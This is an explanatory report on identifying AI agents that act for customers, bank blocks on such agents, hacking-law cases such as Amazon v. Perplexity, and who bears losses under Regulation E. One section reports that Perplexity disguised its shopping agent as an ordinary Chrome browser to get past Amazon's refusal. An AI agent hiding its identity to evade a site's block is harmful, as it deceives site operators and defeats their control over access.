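"Know Your Agent" is a looser term, modeled on the "know your customer" checks that banks run when someone opens an account. Vendors check who is behind an agent and issue the agent a credential. Skyfire's version, KYAPay, combines this with payments. Verifiable Intent, from Mastercard and Google, is instead a signed record of what the customer told the agent to buy.

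| Method | What a valid check shows | What it leaves open | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label | Nothing certain | Whether the label is true | Amazon requires it |
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a published key sent the request | Whether the customer agreed | OpenAI and Browserbase sign; Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud service can check |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has vetted the operator, and the request was meant for this shop | Whether the customer wants this item at this price | Visa and Cloudflare; Visa consulted Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft |
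| Know Your Agent | A vendor has checked the agent | Often, which customer it works for | Skyfire and a growing number of other vendors |
| Verifiable Intent | The customer gave a particular instruction | Whether the agent is secure | Mastercard and Google |

None of these methods identifies the person who entered the password. The power company can use a valid signature from OpenAI to learn which business to call when something goes wrong, but the signature is no better a reason to skip the one-time code than an aggregator's network address was.

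FDX separates three things a site might want to know: which application is acting and who operates it, which model powers it, and whom it acts for. Most schemes address only one of these, and the market concentrates on the agent itself. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, an organization's identifier does not prove that a particular running agent belongs to it, and an open session does not prove that anyone delegated authority to the agent.

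A site could itself link an agent to the customer it works for. The customer would log in with a passkey and register one agent's key, and the site would then accept that key only for that customer's account. This would work for home-built agents too, because no company has to vouch for them. The customer could cancel the key at any time, much like an access token.

Meta is developing something similar with Sierra, which makes AI customer-service software. Their protocol, Poppy, covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Meta cited Poppy when asked how Muse would cope if more banks shut agents out. Poppy would not resolve Amazon's other complaint, that Meta's agent can see customers' order histories at all.

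### Whether agents need their own identity

FDX's members agree on most of the problems that agents cause but not on this one. FDX's *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026) sets out two opposed views. Some members think the existing arrangements are enough, because a company already registers, signs a contract and goes through risk checks before it can use a bank's API. In their view, an agent has "no independent standing", so the company is responsible for whatever its agent does, just as it is for its scripts.

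Other members want a new signal that shows which agent acted or who operated it, so banks can trace a mistake and decide who should fix it.

The first view is right about who should be responsible. If a fintech company's agent empties an account, responsibility shouldn't depend on whether the agent had a name. But a bank also needs to be able to stop a single agent. Suppose a company runs three agents through the same API credentials and an attacker hijacks one. A bank that can't tell them apart has to cut off the company and all its customers. If each agent had its own label, the bank could block the hijacked one and leave the other two running. The company could add these labels easily, because it already knows which agent sent each request.

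The first view also doesn't help when an agent logs in with the customer's password, because there is no contract or registration. FDX's April brief found the identification problem acute in this case. New signals would help sites identify large operators that are willing to use them. But dishonest operators won't sign anything, and neither will many home-built agents, so a site will always receive some visits from software it can't identify.

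Too many registers would also cause problems. FDX reported that at its July webinar, Sean Estrada of Stripe warned against every bank keeping its own list of trusted agents. If each of the 9,000 apps and services on Plaid's network had to register with each of its 12,000 institutions, they would need 108 million registrations. Aggregators grew by making those separate arrangements unnecessary, and Visa and Cloudflare could come to play the same role for agents. A small developer that neither company approved might then be shut out of thousands of sites at once.

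### Who blocks agents and who admits them

In June 2026, two industry leaders warned at an American Banker conference that banks' fraud and identity checks weren't built for software that acts as the customer. By October, several of the largest financial companies had begun turning AI agents away.

Dimon told investors on October 13 that JPMorgan would not let in "just any outside agent". A spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses agents it detects logging in with customers' credentials, but supports sharing data through open banking providers. Muse probably still has some access, since it reads bank data through Plaid, which has an agreement with JPMorgan.

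The following day, Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the broker was stopping unauthorized agents that tried to log in as clients. He objected to outside software using clients' credentials beyond Schwab's control, not to AI as such, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Royal Bank of Canada announced its own block on October 27, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

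| Company | What it refuses | What it allows or plans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Agents that log in with the customer's credentials | Data sharing through open banking providers | Hong |
| Citi | Agent logins and transactions on its digital platforms | Not reported | 财联社 |
| Bank of America | Unrestricted agent access | A person must help authorize money leaving an account | 财联社 |
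| Charles Schwab | Unauthorized agent logins | A planned channel for balances and research, without transfers | 财联社 |
| Royal Bank of Canada | Personal agents in online banking and its other digital services | Not reported | PYMNTS |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Payments and withdrawals by AI assistants | Portfolio analysis and trades that the customer approves | Hong |

These blocks probably stop fewer agents than the announcements suggest. Many banks can't tell whether an agent is following the customer's instructions, and one executive told Mills that they struggle to distinguish one agent from another. Some banks have tracked agents contacting their call centers. Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking agents, although a spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That may be true if the agents it found were all working for customers who had shared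 their passwords.

Banks also have money at stake. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could set off a new kind of bank run by constantly moving customers' money to whichever account pays the most. According to 财联社, the average US checking account pays about 0.1 percent, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3 to 5 percent. A $10,000 balance would therefore earn about $10 a year in the average checking account and $330 to $500 in the higher-paying ones. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear completely exaggerated, because higher rates have long existed and customers can already switch online in a few minutes. But many customers never get around to switching, and an agent would do it for them.

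This gives banks a reason to refuse agents that move money, even if the agents are safe. It is a much weaker reason to refuse agents that only read account data, and according to Mills, most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving toward it. Schwab's plan takes the right approach by closing the password route and opening another for known software that excludes transfers. Schwab should also let competing assistants see the same data as Charley, the AI assistant it promotes to clients. Otherwise its security argument will look as self-interested as PNC's recommendation of Zelle.

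Other companies are competing for customers annoyed by these blocks. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that smaller US banks have begun to give agents access to accounts while JPMorgan and others restrict it. Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. If agents on these platforms cause few losses, the large banks will find it hard to defend a general ban. But Scalable's results will provide little evidence about agents that move money freely, since agents on its platform can't make payments or withdraw anything.

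Demand may also be weaker than Muse's downloads suggest. In a PYMNTS survey, only 35 percent of consumers said they would let an agent access their saved payment credentials. A bank that blocks agents today therefore loses few customers, and most customers can still connect a budgeting app.

A power company has an easier decision than a bank because someone who gets into a customer's account can do less harm. They can see the address and past bills, and perhaps pay a bill. An agent that logs in once a month to pay costs the company no more to serve than the customer would. The company can let the agent in whether or not it identifies itself, and ask for a one-time code before anyone changes the contact details or the account that receives refunds. It still has to stop credential stuffing, but it can do that without working out whether a visitor is a person, because the attack shows up as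 one source trying hundreds of accounts, mostly with wrong passwords.

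## Checking whether the access is lawful

A website that can't reliably block an agent can still write to the agent's operator and tell it to stop. If the customer wants the agent to continue, the operator has the customer's permission despite the website's refusal. In the United States, companies have mostly litigated these disputes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

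So far, whether the access is lawful depends on whose computer contacts the site. A company that logs in from its own servers is at serious risk of breaking the law if it continues after the site has refused it access. A federal appeals court decided in August 2026 that when the software runs on the customer's computer, the customer is the one entering the site, so the software's maker is probably not hacking.

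### What the hacking law forbids

The CFAA carries criminal penalties and lets an injured company sue. To win the kind of claim websites bring against scrapers, a company must show that someone obtained information by intentionally accessing its computer without authorization or going beyond the access they had. It must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

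The loss threshold is rarely an obstacle, because the cost of investigating counts toward it. Two engineers paid $75 an hour to trace unexplained logins would pass it in a week. The difficult part is authorization. The customer may use the account, but the bank owns the computers, and the law does not specify whose permission matters when they disagree.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers people who enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who open permitted ones for a bad reason. By that reasoning, customers who open their own accounts to supply a budgeting app with data stay within their access, even if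 the bank objects to the app.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping pages open to the public is not access without authorization. This ruling helps an agent that compares kettles on public product pages, but not one that reads bank statements or order histories, because those are behind a login.

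### First Union and Power Ventures

In December 1999, First Union became the first bank to sue an aggregation provider. The case could have settled early whether a customer's password was enough to authorize access, but First Union dropped it and later offered aggregation itself. That reversal is good evidence that customers wanted the service, but it did not clarify the law. TD Bank and PNC later sued Plaid over copied logos and advertising, so those suits did not test whether a password was enough either.

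The closest precedent involved Power Ventures, whose website let people see several social networks in one place, much as an aggregator did for bank accounts. Users gave it their Facebook logins, and in a 2008 promotion it used their accounts to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its network address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

When the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power in 2016, it used a comparison that fits fintech well. In it, a woman lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box, and he arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank throws him out and bans him. He still has her key, but he can't come back because he needs both her permission to open the box and the bank's permission to be in the building.

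The court accepted that the users' permission was arguably enough until Facebook sent its letter. It also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not, on its own, violate the CFAA. So a company in Power's position could rely on the customer's permission until the site specifically told it to stop.

A bank could therefore make an aggregator's logins potentially unlawful by sending one letter. Wells Fargo sent Trustly two such letters in October 2025, and Trustly was still scraping five months later. A court in California would have to take those letters seriously, although Trustly could argue that federal law gives bank customers a right to their data, and that Facebook's users had no such right.

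### Why Amazon sued Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, according to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The requests to Amazon come from the user's own browser.

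By Amazon's account, Amazon and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reported that Perplexity then resumed the shopping by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store.

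Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string, the short text label that identifies a browser, whenever the Assistant was active. Perplexity refused because the label would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Refusing was rational for a company whose product has to work on the largest shopping site, but it weakened Perplexity's claim that it was only helping customers do what they were entitled to do, since an operator confident of that right could have identified its agent and argued about the block.

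In November 2025 Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. PYMNTS's *Court Blocks Amazon Ban on Perplexity AI Agents* reports that Amazon alleged breach of its terms of service and possible violations of federal and California computer-fraud law. Amazon sued the same month under the CFAA and California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Perplexity called the demand bullying and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

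### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorization after the letter and had sent private user data to its own servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that it made no difference whether Amazon's customers had permitted the access.

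The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

The order never took effect. Eight days later, two Ninth Circuit judges paused it while Perplexity appealed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

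If *Power Ventures* was the right comparison, the judge applied it correctly, because Amazon had objected in writing and Perplexity had continued. Critics objected to the comparison itself. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a post on Eric Goldman's internet-law blog, argued that the opinion ignored what was new in the case, that the agent acted as the user's delegated representative.

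### The arguments on appeal

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that its Comet agent did nothing different from a person visiting Amazon with a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). In its own brief, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

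The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. The brief argued that a violation of the law requires access, and that Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's servers. EFF also advises programmers who build tools for using websites in new ways, and it believes large companies use the CFAA to bully them.

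The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, which suggests that many businesses expect agents on their sites.

At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old hacking law to AI agents, according to *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026). Judge Eric Tung suggested one possible view, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news story carried by Stockopedia.

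### The August ruling

On August 4, Tung and two other judges unanimously threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The panel reached this conclusion in a few steps:

- The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to a person or a company. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool.
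- A company can act through a tool, so the court also asked whether Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's servers. It had received screenshots and sent back instructions, but the user's browser did all the communicating with Amazon.
- If the law was ambiguous, the court had to read it in favor of the accused, as courts do with criminal statutes. Amazon's reading could also have made criminals of the people who used Comet.

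The court also had to address its own precedent, *Power Ventures*. The dispute there was about authorization, and the judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. The panel found a closer case in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a trial judge considered a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. Comet's Assistant did more than collect data passively, but as with the extension, the company's servers did not contact the website's servers.

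The ruling did not answer whether a customer's permission is enough when the site operator says no. The judges decided that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so they did not consider whether it was authorized.

The California claim failed for the same reason, though the reasoning looks weaker there. The state law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. A server that sends a browser instructions to click a particular button arguably causes such input. The panel replied that the law still focuses on the person accessing the computer or causing the access, and it took that person to be the user. The California Supreme Court has final authority on state law and could disagree.

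Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon complained that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also found the evidence of security risks limited. They said that keeping the Assistant off Amazon would give shoppers fewer options and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

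The court limited its decision to "access" under the CFAA, and to the Assistant's use of Amazon on the evidence before the panel. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as trespass and negligence. The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

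The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Courts outside the circuit may or may not follow the decision.

### Amazon's petition and the paper towels

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before 11 judges. Its best argument was about customers who never mention Amazon. A user might type "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software would choose the store, use the customer's stored login and click through the account pages. "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions," Amazon wrote.

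This is a good objection to the claim that the user enters the site, because a person who asks only for paper towels lets the software choose the shop. It does not apply when a customer writes "reorder the paper towels I bought on Amazon last month", and a court would have to read the request to tell the two cases apart. Amazon's test would also produce odd results, because the same clicks on the same computer could be hacking by Perplexity or shopping by the customer, depending on how the customer worded the request.

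Amazon also argued that the panel had used the wrong standard of review, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). Appeals judges are supposed to leave an injunction alone unless the trial judge applied the wrong legal rule, or applied the right one in an illogical, implausible or unsupported way. The panel thought Judge Chesney was mistaken about what access means.

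The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents software companies, supported the petition. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association argued that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, and that the judges had given too little weight to evidence of Perplexity's control. The second argument has some force, because Perplexity wrote the Assistant, ran the model that chose each click, and decided to omit the label. The user could start or stop a task but had little control over the steps in between.

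On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's bid and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then went back to the trial court. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about whether its servers contacted Amazon's. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could still affect the hacking claim, because the August decision rested on the evidence then available. If Amazon can prove that the servers did make contact, Perplexity can no longer rely on the fact that protected it.

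### Would the ruling have protected an aggregator?

Aggregators could argue, much as Perplexity did, that the customer owned the account, chose the app, typed in the password and wanted the data. Their customers also chose the site more clearly than the shopper who asked for paper towels, because they picked a specific bank, such as Wells Fargo, when linking an account.

But an aggregator's script logged in from the aggregator's own servers. By the August court's reasoning, the aggregator accessed the bank, and whether it was allowed to depends on *Power Ventures*. Judge Tung's picture of a user who hands over the key fits an aggregator almost literally, because customers gave it their bank logins.

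A bank would also find it easier than Amazon did to show harm. It could cite the FBI's $3.5 million case or the fraud rates among customers who shared their logins. Neither proves that aggregators caused the fraud, but a judge deciding on an injunction asks only whether harm is likely.

The aggregator could avoid this problem by moving the script to the customer's phone, where the app would log in to the bank and send the transactions to the aggregator. This would be less convenient, since phones are sometimes off or offline at night and an app that starts by itself uses battery. It would be safer for the customer in one respect, because the password need not leave the phone.

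### Agents that run in the cloud

Many AI agents work more like the aggregator than like Comet, because their browsers run in the operator's data center. Suppose a customer asks two agents to pay the same electricity bill, one using a browser on the customer's laptop and the other using a rented cloud browser. Both models receive the same screenshots and return the same clicks. If the power company has told both operators to stay off its site, only the operator using the cloud browser faces much risk under the hacking law.

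| Setup | Computer that contacts the site | Hacking claim against the operator after a written refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Comet on a shopper's laptop | The shopper's | Unlikely to succeed in the Ninth Circuit |
| Agent that a customer assembled and runs at home | The customer's | No separate operator to sue |
| Aggregator's overnight script | The aggregator's | Likely to succeed if a court applies *Power Ventures* |
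| Agent in the operator's data center | The operator's | Undecided, but close to the aggregator's position |

A cloud operator could still argue that the customer is accessing the site. The court's point that an AI agent is a tool applies equally well when the agent runs in a data center, and someone who rents a remote computer and logs in to a bank from it is the person accessing the bank. Goldman, who teaches internet law, compares the question to *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a video recorder kept on the cable company's premises. The court in that case held that customers who pressed the record button made the copies, even though the company owned the machines.

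The comparison with a recorder is weaker for an agent that chooses its own steps, because a recorder follows the user's command, while the operator's model decides which pages to open. Ropes & Gray warns that the result may differ if an agent communicates directly with another company's servers or has greater autonomy. An operator with a cloud agent should therefore assume that a written refusal from a site ends its permission, and either stop logging in there or negotiate.

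EFF's reading of the decision is somewhat friendlier to operators. EFF emphasizes that Perplexity's instructions to the Assistant did not give it the kind of control that would make Perplexity the one accessing Amazon. If control is what matters, a cloud operator that gives the customer a live view of the browser and a stop button has a better case than one that runs tasks overnight. But Ropes & Gray thinks the lack of contact between servers was decisive, and a careful operator would plan for that reading.

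The distinction is hard to defend as policy because it gives operators a legal reason to run their agents on customers' laptops, where websites find them hardest to detect. Running agents there does benefit customers by keeping the browser session, and whatever is stored with it, off the operator's servers, although Perplexity's version still sent screenshots to the company.

### Terms of service and other claims

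The court pointed Amazon toward contract law. A website's terms can ban AI agents outright. Amazon's popup for people who sent Meta's Muse to its store reads, in part, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's shoppers accepted its terms, but Perplexity, which makes the browser, may not have. Amazon could look for accounts that Perplexity's staff opened to test the product, since anyone who opens an account accepts the terms. It could also argue that Perplexity knowingly led shoppers to break their agreements, which is a separate legal wrong in many states.

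In *hiQ*, LinkedIn lost on the hacking law in the appeals court, but the trial judge then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The parties settled with a $500,000 judgment for LinkedIn and a permanent ban on hiQ. So a company that relies on the appeals court's ruling to scrape can still lose on a contract claim.

Amazon's losses would be harder to prove. If the Assistant buys a $12 pack of paper towels, Amazon has made a sale but lost the chance to show the shopper advertisements. That loss is hard to price for one order, so a ban is worth more to Amazon than damages.

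Another old claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, in this case a server. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the owner must show damage to the computer system or interference with how it works. The banks that complained about server strain in 2015 might have shown this against an aggregator that logged in to thousands of accounts at the busiest hour. An agent that opens a dozen pages for one shopper causes no such harm, though millions of agents might.

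Goldman also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman suggests Amazon could win against Perplexity in a similar way if courts look closely at how much a software company helps its users. He expects the limit on that help to be hard to predict and expensive to argue about.

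An Amazon spokesperson defended the company's right to refuse by telling Bloomberg that food delivery apps respect restaurants' decisions about whether to take part, and that travel agencies do the same with airlines. These comparisons fit Muse better than Comet. A delivery app advertises the restaurant and takes orders under its own name, while Comet's Assistant works inside the customer's own browser and account. It is more like a neighbor who shops from the customer's list, whom shops can also turn away, though few do.

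### Claims against the customer

If the user is the one who accesses the site, the site may have to enforce its refusal against its own customers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against people who use Comet.

Such a claim looks weak. Under *Van Buren*, the question is whether the customers entered a part of the system that was closed to them. Using a forbidden tool to reach their own order history breaks the terms, but they have valid accounts and the history was open to them. That would change if Amazon closed an account and the customer's agent kept logging in through someone else's.

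A contract claim against a customer is stronger in law, but suing shoppers over small purchases would be expensive and attract publicity. Closing the customer's account is cheaper and doesn't require going to court. Losing a shopping account is a nuisance, but losing a bank account that handles your salary, rent and savings could be serious, and a customer who gave an agent their bank password probably never compared that risk with the time saved. Perplexity knew from Amazon's letter that Amazon had refused its agent, but its users did not. Agent operators should warn users when they know that a site has refused the agent.

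People who build their own agents deal with the site with no company in between. They face little risk under the hacking law while they use their own accounts on their own computers, but the site's terms apply to them in full.

Goldman sees no easy answer on how far courts should enforce such terms. If every site could forbid ordinary tools in its fine print, people would have to check for permission before daily activities or risk legal trouble. Yet sites need the power to refuse hostile visitors, and they will always claim more power than they need. A reasonable compromise would be for courts to enforce a refusal if the site gives a specific reason, such as that the agent hides what it is or stores passwords, and tells customers how they may use an agent instead. Amazon's complaint about the missing label would meet the first condition, but a ban on all outside agents by a company that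 offers its own shopping assistant would not.

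## Settling who bears a loss

Even if a court finds that an agent's operator broke no law by logging in, the customer may still have lost money. For US bank accounts, Regulation E largely determines who pays. It implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which limits what customers lose to unauthorized transfers. Banks and aggregators argued for years about whether customers lost this protection by sharing their passwords. In most cases, customers kept it. Customers of AI agents are in a weaker position, because under Regulation E customers bear the loss when someone they trusted with an account does more than they asked.

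### What makes a transfer unauthorized

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. This covers a transfer made by a thief who logs in with a stolen password and sends himself $3,000. It doesn't cover a transfer that a customer is tricked into sending to a fake landlord, because the customer initiated it. If the customer and the bank disagree, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks.

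The customer's share of an unauthorized loss depends on how quickly they report it. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets these limits for a lost or stolen card, code or password:

| When the customer reports | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
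| After those 60 days | Up to $500 of the earlier transfers, plus everything taken after the 60th day and before the report |

The bank can charge the customer for delay only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example from the official commentary. A customer learns on Monday that their debit card has been stolen. The thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, and the customer calls the bank on Friday. The customer owes $50 of the first transfer and all of the second, $150 in total, because a call by Wednesday would have stopped only the second.

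The 60-day limit can cost the customer far more. Suppose a thief takes $5 as a test, the bank sends the statement showing it on January 31, and the customer never looks. If the thief takes $3,000 on April 10, the customer could have to bear all of it. People who let an agent pay their bills may stop reading their statements, which makes this more likely. But an agent could check every statement on the day it arrives and alert the customer. Benton notes that someone else can report the problem on the customer's behalf, although the bank may ask for proof that they are acting for the customer.

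Carelessness doesn't remove the protection. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, written for banks, explain that a customer who wrote a PIN on a debit card keeps the same limits on liability. A bank's contract also can't reduce the customer's rights under the law.

### The exception for someone the customer trusted

If you give a housemate your debit card and PIN to withdraw $40 and the housemate withdraws $400, you bear the whole loss. Regulation E's protection against unauthorized transfers excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer "furnished" the means of access, and its official commentary makes the customer fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. The exception ends when the customer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

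Customers who typed their bank passwords into a budgeting app gave someone else the means to access their accounts. Some banks tried to make these customers waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, according to the CFPB. The waivers violated the act, and the bureau worried that banks would use them to refuse every claim from a customer who had ever used an aggregator, even if the bank didn't know whether the aggregator was involved in the loss.

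Banks also tried to move the cost to the aggregators. In February 2017 the American Bankers Association (2017) asked the CFPB to declare aggregators "service providers" under the act and make them liable for unauthorized transfers above the customer's own share. Under Regulation E, a service provider is a company that issues its own means of access to an account at a bank with which it has no agreement, and it takes over much of the duty to fix errors.

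Regulators were slow to settle the matter. In March 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that market participants disagreed over reimbursing aggregators' customers and that key regulators were "reluctant to act prematurely", according to Reg Report's *GAO Recommends Improvements for Interagency Coordination in Regulating Fintech* (2018). In that report, *Financial Technology*, GAO also found no published complaints against prominent data aggregators in the CFPB's complaint database for 2012 to 2017. This is weak evidence that nobody lost money, because a customer whose account was emptied would normally complain about the bank.

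The CFPB answered most of the question in FAQs it published in 2021. In one example, a customer shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer, and a hacker steals them from that company and uses them to send money from the account. The transfer is unauthorized, and the bank must treat it like any other theft. Regulation E's exception for transfers made by someone the customer gave access to doesn't apply, because the customer gave nothing to the hacker. The same reasoning protects someone who reads a password to a caller posing as the bank. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) saw this as affirming the regulation's existing commentary on access obtained by fraud.

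The FAQs don't mention aggregators, and they are a compliance aid, not a regulation. But in issuing its 2024 data-access rule, the CFPB wrote that banks still had to resolve errors when thieves used credentials stolen in a data breach. It also refused to make aggregators service providers, because customers often can't tell whether a strange transfer came from shared data and shouldn't have to work out which company to call. This is a good reason to let customers start with their bank. The bureau is now reconsidering the 2024 rule, but the duty to refund comes from the 1978 act, not the rule.

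None of this protects a customer if the trusted company itself makes the bad transfer. The CFPB's examples involve outsiders who stole access or tricked the customer into giving it. If an aggregator with permission to move $300 had moved $3,000 by mistake, the bank could have compared the aggregator to the housemate. Aggregators mostly read data, so this question rarely mattered for them, but it matters a great deal for an agent that pays bills.

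### How banks got the money back

After a bank refunds a customer, it can sometimes recover the money from another company. This is easiest when a business pulls a payment from the account over the ACH network, which carries transfers between US banks. If a dishonest shop uses a customer's account number to pull $3,000, the customer's bank refunds the customer and reclaims the money from the shop's bank, which then has to pursue the shop. The shop's bank has to repay the money because it started the payment and, under the network's rules, guaranteed that the customer had authorized it.

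If a thief logs in as the customer and sends $3,000, the customer's own bank starts the payment, so no other bank has guaranteed it. The customer's bank can try to recover the money from the thief, who usually can't be found, or from the company that lost the password. Recovering it from the company is much easier if the bank has a contract with it.

Banks therefore asked aggregators for indemnities, which are promises to reimburse the bank for losses the aggregator causes. The contracts are rarely public, but in comments on the 2024 rule, several banks asked the CFPB to let them refuse access to companies that would not accept indemnity and insurance terms. Insurance matters because an aggregator may be unable to pay what it promised. If thieves used one breach to take $3,000 from each of 1,000 customers, the aggregator would owe the banks about $3 million, and a small company might go bankrupt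 instead of paying.

Aggregators and apps replied that contracts with each bank were expensive to negotiate and that banks could use the terms as a pretext for refusing access. Both sides thought such contracts would mainly protect the largest banks. The American Bankers Association had written in 2017 that large banks could impose data protection terms on aggregators, while community banks typically lacked the resources to negotiate.

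The Consumer Bankers Association (2024) asked the CFPB not to make banks share the details needed to start a payment or, if it did require this, to put appropriate liability on the companies that received them. The association complained that aggregators used their own terms to limit their liability. It also wanted separate agreements and separate consent for services that move money.

The CFPB declined to divide losses among the companies. It reasoned that its rule required banks to share data, not to let outside companies make payments, and that network rules and contracts already determined who paid in the end. That is reasonable for pull payments, where the guarantee works well. But it left the cost of stolen passwords to contracts, which an aggregator that scraped a bank's site without permission had not signed.

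### The European Union and New Zealand

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gives banks a right to compensation that US banks have to negotiate. If a customer's payment through a licensed payment company turns out to be unauthorized, the bank must normally refund the customer by the end of the next business day. If the payment company was responsible, it must compensate the bank immediately on request. The company has to prove that its own part of the payment worked properly, and it must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

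The customer usually bears no more than €50 of a loss, but bears all of it after acting fraudulently or with gross negligence. So the customer doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake, and the bank doesn't need a contract with every payment company. This arrangement covers only licensed companies, so it excludes an AI company that logs in with a customer's password without a license. The bank could also argue that handing over the password was gross negligence.

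In New Zealand, banks' own terms mattered more. Services such as POLi, which lets people pay online shops from their bank accounts, asked for customers' banking logins, which allegedly breached the banks' terms. According to the NZ Herald, a bank might refuse to refund an unrelated theft because the customer had once used such a service. The newspaper thought the Banking Ombudsman, who handles disputes between customers and banks, would be unlikely to accept this, but only customers who complained would benefit.

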